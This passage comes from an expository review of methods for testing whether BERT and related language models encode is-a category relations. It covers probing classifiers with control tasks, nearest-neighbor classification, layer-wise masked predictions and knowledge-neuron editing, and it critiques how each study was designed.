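Generalizing from similar cases may not make up for the missing statement either. In the experiment with invented entities, the training data stated ruper's missing property for its partner. But with "animal", the statement is missing for sparrows and hawks too, for the same reason as for robins, so the model has few similar cases to generalize from. It would have to combine "a robin is a bird" with "birds are animals", which is the kind of two-step inference that BERT failed to learn from artificial facts.

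A fairer test would compare equally uninformative completions, such as "animal" and "instrument" after "A robin is an". Writers have little reason to state either, since the first is obvious and the second is false, so the comparison depends less on what they consider worth saying. The model should prefer "animal" here and "instrument" after "A hammer is an". A model that passes has at least linked "robin" and "hammer" to the right broad categories, even if neither completion ranks near the top among all possible words.

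## Comparisons with the model's internal representations

Completions show only the information that reaches the model's output. BERT's ranking for "A robin is a ___" comes directly from the final vector at the blank. Researchers can also examine the vectors at other positions and layers, and their findings can conflict with the completions.

The vector for "robin" might contain the information that robins are birds without affecting the prediction at the masked position. Attention has to carry the information to that position, where it has to raise the score of "bird" above the scores of all other tokens. The left-to-right models that Zhou and colleagues studied had a similar problem with negation. A model can also predict "bird" without representing that robins are birds, since an association between the two words may be enough to put "bird" first.

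Most studies of internal vectors use probing classifiers, like the one Ravichander and colleagues trained. The main weakness of a prompt is that its wording may not convey the intended question, as the large differences in results between Hanna and Mareček's prompts showed. A classifier avoids this problem because it does not need a worded question. However, it is trained on labeled examples, so it may learn the task itself and reveal little about the vectors, which is its main weakness.

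### A classifier that can learn nonsense

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this weakness is. They used vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, and trained classifiers to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and trained the classifiers again. These random labels have no meaning, so a classifier can only memorize them. A classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

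| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three classifiers score similarly on the real task. But the second does nearly as well with random answers, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar classifier does slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

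Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but probes on the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorize their labels.

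*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task's random labels are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible classifier just memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the classifier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode a property. That may be right, but a model can encode a property without using it.

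A control task with random labels is less helpful when the category test uses words the classifier wasn't trained on. No classifier can memorize random labels for words it hasn't seen, so even a very powerful one would score near chance on the control. It could still take a shortcut on the real task, for instance by learning to recognize birds and vehicles separately, as Ravichander and colleagues' classifier may have done.

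### The nearest labeled pair

Lin and Ng used a method with no weights to train. They took pairs of nouns from WordNet, with an example sentence for each noun, and ran the sentences through the smaller BERT. They then joined the two nouns' final vectors into one. To classify a new pair, they found the closest of 1,998 labeled pairs and copied its label.

This gave the right label for 72.6% of 3,996 test pairs, half of which were true is-a pairs. Guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was 65.2% on the true pairs, so it must have been about 80% on the false ones.

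Lin and Ng also tested transitivity, using 666 chains of three senses. In one chain, a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artifact, so a humanoid is an artifact. When the method correctly accepted the first two steps, it accepted the conclusion 82.4% of the time. They conclude that BERT cannot make logically consistent predictions.

That conclusion attributes to BERT what may be a property of the method. For a test pair (a, c) and a labeled pair (a′, c′), the squared distance is

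d² = |a − a′|² + |c − c′|²

The first term compares the two first words, and the second compares the two second words. Neither compares a with c, so the method doesn't directly measure how "humanoid" is related to "artifact". It can only find a labeled pair whose words resemble them.

The method may also have used a shortcut. In every true pair the second word is the more general one, while Lin and Ng drew the false pairs at random from two different paths through WordNet. A very general second word, such as "object", therefore suggests a true pair almost regardless of the first word. If the method has accepted both steps of a chain, the first word probably looks specific and the last one general, so the method will tend to accept the conclusion. It accepted 66.2% of the conclusions overall, and this shortcut alone might explain the rise to 82.4%.

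*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* also criticizes Lin and Ng for including conclusions as well as single steps in their labeled examples. The examples therefore already contained the kind of pair that was supposed to test transitivity, so the method's successes and failures provide little evidence about whether BERT can infer "a robin is an animal" from "a robin is a bird".

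### Telling general words from specific ones

Klubička and Kelleher (2023) measured a shortcut of this kind in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, using Word2Vec and a similar method, GloVe, rather than BERT. Their classifier received the vectors of two words in an is-a relation, such as "north" and "direction", and predicted which was the hypernym. A score of .5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

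| What the classifier received | Word2Vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | .92 | .93 |
| Half of each word's vector | .89 | .91 to .92 |
| One word only | .85 | .85 |

A classifier given only the word "direction" can't determine how it is related to a hidden word, yet it scores .85. Most words in WordNet are usually hyponyms and a few are usually hypernyms, and the vectors evidently contain enough information to distinguish the two groups.

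A classifier given two words can score higher without inferring the relation between them, although Klubička and Kelleher take the higher scores as evidence that the classifier inferred it. It can estimate how general each word is and pick the more general, which would work for most pairs without any information about whether, for example, north is a direction. Every pair in the data was a true is-a pair, so the test couldn't distinguish this strategy from inferring the relation.

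They also trained vectors on artificial text, made by following random paths through WordNet's hierarchy and recording the words along the way. Word2Vec did slightly better with 9 million words of this text than with 100 billion words of news. The GloVe vectors from the artificial text stored some of the hierarchy in their length. When only the length was kept, the classifier still scored .66 with these vectors, but it scored at chance with GloVe vectors from ordinary text. Training on ordinary text evidently did not lead GloVe to encode the hierarchy in vector length, although the resulting vectors contained much of the same information in another form.

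### A stricter test

*Relation Geometry* (July 2026) was designed to close most of these loopholes. It tests hypernyms, hyponyms, wholes, parts, synonyms and opposites, along with unrelated pairs. The words come from articles in which people had marked the WordNet sense of every noun, and the two words in a pair always come from different sentences. No word in the test pairs appeared in the training pairs in any form. The classifier trained only on direct is-a links, so it had to generalize to indirect ones.

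The classifier scores a pair of words w and v for each relation r:

z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

Here e_w and e_v are the words' vectors, and W_r is a matrix the classifier learns for that relation. Unlike in Lin and Ng's distance, every number in one vector can interact with every number in the other, so the score depends on the combination of the two words.

The table shows the results for fastText (a relative of Word2Vec), ModernBERT, the diffusion model LLaDA and the left-to-right model Llama 3.1. LLaDA and Llama have 8 billion parameters each, about 20 times as many as ModernBERT. The researchers also trained the same classifier on random vectors and subtracted that score from each model's score, so zero means the model's vectors did no better than random ones.

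| | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing hypernyms | .12 | .23 | .19 | .25 |
| Recognizing opposites | .16 | .07 | .04 | .15 |
| Recognizing unrelated pairs | .36 | .42 | .28 | .46 |
| Hypernyms right in both orders | .06 | .12 | .04 | .18 |
| Indirect hypernyms | −.06 | .11 | −.02 | .15 |

ModernBERT's vectors separate related words from unrelated ones much better than they separate one relation from another. Completions show the same contrast between knowledge of association and knowledge of relations. The fourth row shows results for a test of direction, in which swapping the two words should change the classifier's label from "hypernym" to "hyponym". Before the subtraction, ModernBERT scored .17 on this test, so the classifier got both orders right for only about one hypernym pair in six. Scores for indirect hypernyms fell as the distance in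 the hierarchy grew.

The results are low partly because the test is hard. The hypernym data covered 3,571 pairs of word senses, and keeping the training and test words apart would leave roughly 2,000 of them for each round of training. W_r has more than a million entries for ModernBERT, so the classifier may have missed a pattern that was there. The researchers suggest that their results count against the idea that a model can learn word senses from text alone. Failures by one kind of classifier are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out more complex patterns.

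*Relation Geometry* recounts an earlier study by Limisiewicz and Mareček with results more favorable to BERT. About twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors were enough to predict a word's depth in WordNet's hierarchy and the distance between two words in it. But the two words had to be in the same sentence, where the surrounding text may have provided clues.

With prompts, models completed opposites better than any other relation in Cao and colleagues' comparison with 48 people, but here opposites are among the hardest relations to recognize from the vectors (see the row for opposites). The comparison is rough because the two studies used different masked models and the vector study had only 137 pairs of opposite senses. Still, the difference makes sense if Cao and colleagues are right that the completions come from stock phrases, which needn't arrange the vectors of opposites in any regular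 way.

*Relation Geometry* also tested how much of the information comes from the words and how much from their contexts. Replacing the words with masks lowered ModernBERT's score for hypernyms by .11 on average, while disrupting the attention to their contexts lowered it by .15. Llama's score fell by .17 without the words and by only .06 without the contexts. A masked model's vector for "robin" therefore seems to depend a good deal on the sentence around it. This is consistent with how the model was trained and with Ravichander and colleagues' finding that BERT could often choose the right category for a word it couldn't see. For indirect hypernyms, however, ModernBERT depended more on the word than on its context.

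### Completions from the middle of the network

Another way to look inside BERT needs no classifier. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) took the vector at the masked position after each of the smaller BERT's 12 layers and applied the step that normally turns the final vector into completions. This gave them a ranking of completions for every layer. They did this for all 55,590 tokens in a collection of online reviews, masking one at a time.

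In "they fixed my ___ doors", the top completions changed as follows:

| Layer | Top completions |
|---|---|
| 3 | own, new, prison, personal, old |
| 6 | own, private, bedroom, parking, damn |
| 12 | car, garage, front, apartment, bedroom |

The missing word was "garage". The completions from layer 3 are mostly words that could follow "my" in any sentence, while those from layer 12 are things that have doors.

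Aoyama and Schneider summarized the trend by calculating the average layer at which accuracy improved:

E = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ_ℓ Δ(ℓ)

where Δ(ℓ) is the gain in accuracy from the layer before ℓ. The average for getting the right part of speech was 3.68, and for getting the exact word it was 5.22. With nouns the gap was wider, at 3.98 and 7.53. BERT therefore tends to settle that the gap needs a noun several layers before it settles which one.

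Only the model's last layer learned to produce completions. If "bird" ranks low when the output step is applied to layer 6, the information may be missing from that layer, or it may be there in a form that the output step can't read. A high rank in a middle layer is therefore easier to interpret than a low one.

The earlier work didn't test is-a sentences, but its method of reading predictions at each layer would suit them well. BERT's top completion for "A daisy is a ___" is often "daisy". If "flower" ranked first at layer 9 and "daisy" overtook it at layer 12, the category would have been available before repetition of the noun displaced it. If "flower" never ranked first at any layer, that explanation would have less support.

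### Changing a few units

With these methods, researchers only observe the network. To find out whether BERT uses some piece of information, they have to change that information in the network and see whether the completion changes.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this with the smaller BERT. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, which contains 3,072 units. Dai and colleagues think of these units as a memory, in which certain inputs activate a unit and the unit then adds its own stored vector to the result. To find the units that matter for a fact, they gave each one a score:

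Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scores each unit by adding up the effect of its activation on the probability of the right answer as that activation rises from zero to its normal level. It then keeps the units that score high for most wordings of the same fact, about four per fact.

Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing the units that were simply the most active lowered it by only 1.5%. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because for a single unit the integral works out exactly:

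Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

The score is the amount by which the probability falls when that unit is set to zero. Dai and colleagues used this effect to select units, so it is not surprising that the selected units showed it. The small number of units needed to produce the effect is more surprising.

Two other findings don't follow from how the units were selected. The units were more active for web sentences that contained both the subject and the answer (0.485 on average) than for those that contained only the subject (0.019). The researchers also tried to replace facts by editing the units' stored vectors, subtracting the old answer's vector and adding eight times the new answer's. BERT's top completion changed in 48.5% of cases and became the new answer in 34.4%, while the same edit to random units never produced the new answer, so the units help determine the completion. However, BERT also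 uses a word's stored vector to score it at the gap, so adding that vector promotes the word very directly, and an edit can succeed this way without changing any knowledge.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT they found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same upper layers where Dai and colleagues had located facts. Switching off the plural unit made plural words like "these" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to appear with plural nouns. The unit seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

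The edits also rarely changed BERT's choice. On a test of whether "those" or "that" fits a noun, switching off the units lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues tested ROME, a stronger editing method, in left-to-right models. After they used it to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still produced the sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". They conclude that the feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

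Their evidence counts strongly against the idea that a fact is located in four units, but less strongly against the idea that the model has learned the fact. If a network stores the same fact in several places, editing one of them will change some sentences and leave others alone, which is the pattern they found.

Both papers cover category relations only briefly. ParaRel, the collection of facts they used, includes the relation "subclass of", but their worked examples concern relations such as capitals and birthplaces. The example closest to a category relation is occupation, which includes facts such as someone being a politician. When Dai and colleagues erased 20 units connected with occupation, BERT's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) rose by 128% for those facts and by 4% for others.

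A test for categories could use Niu and colleagues' standard. Suppose an edit makes BERT complete "A robin is a ___" with "fish". If the edit changed what BERT has learned about robins, BERT should also become more likely to complete "Robins have ___" with "gills" and less likely to complete it with "feathers", while its completions of "A sparrow is a ___" should stay the same. If only the first completion changes, the edit altered an association between words rather than a category.

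### Having knowledge and using it

Studies of other kinds of model more clearly separate what a model knows about categories from how well it uses that knowledge. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven left-to-right language models with versions trained further on images and text. Every test used text alone. In the main test, the models read a description of a scene, such as a dog on a surfboard, and answered questions like "are there any mammals?" To get credit, a model also had to answer "no" to four versions of the question that named wrong categories.

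The image-trained version did better on the scene questions in six of the seven pairs. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is a feline, or whether it is a vehicle, the two versions scored about the same in most pairs. The word vectors also had almost the same arrangement in both versions. For Qwen2.5, one of the pairs with the largest gaps on the scene questions, the similarities between concepts correlated at .95 across the two versions, which matched WordNet about equally well (.38 and .39).

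Qin and colleagues conclude that training with images left the models' category knowledge mostly unchanged but helped them apply it. A simpler possibility is that this training made the models better at questions about scenes in general. The researchers partly controlled for this by counting "mammal" questions only where the model had already answered the "dog" question correctly, and the models trained with images still did better. They acknowledge that their evidence isn't causal. The study does establish that two models can classify the same things as mammals and still differ in how well they answer questions that depend on that classification. A poor score on a task that requires category knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

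Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, took the opposite approach and kept the language model fixed. They connected Qwen3, a left-to-right model, to an image model that had never learned from text, and trained only a small network that translates between the two. They trained it on questions about specific things, such as whether a picture shows a koala, and in the strictest version they used no pictures labeled with a broader category. The combined system still did better than chance at judging whether a new picture showed an animal.

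The link from koalas to animals must have come from the language model, which had learned it from text. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that "parrot" might go with pictures of bandages, performance on the broader categories fell to chance. Performance held up when they shuffled labels only within a category, such as by swapping parrots with pheasants. So the system wasn't simply turning each picture into a word and looking up the category. Category knowledge from text carried over to pictures only when the members of a category also looked alike.

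Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that left-to-right models hold but don't express. For each question, they measured how often right answers ranked above wrong ones when scored by the model's own probabilities and when scored by a classifier that read its internal vectors. The classifier did better, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases it ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Hewitt and Liang's warning applies here, since the classifier was trained on labeled answers and some of its accuracy may come from that training. The questions were also about individual facts, not categories. Researchers could test BERT similarly by checking whether a classifier can identify "bird" as the right category for the specific words where no prompt gets the model to produce it.
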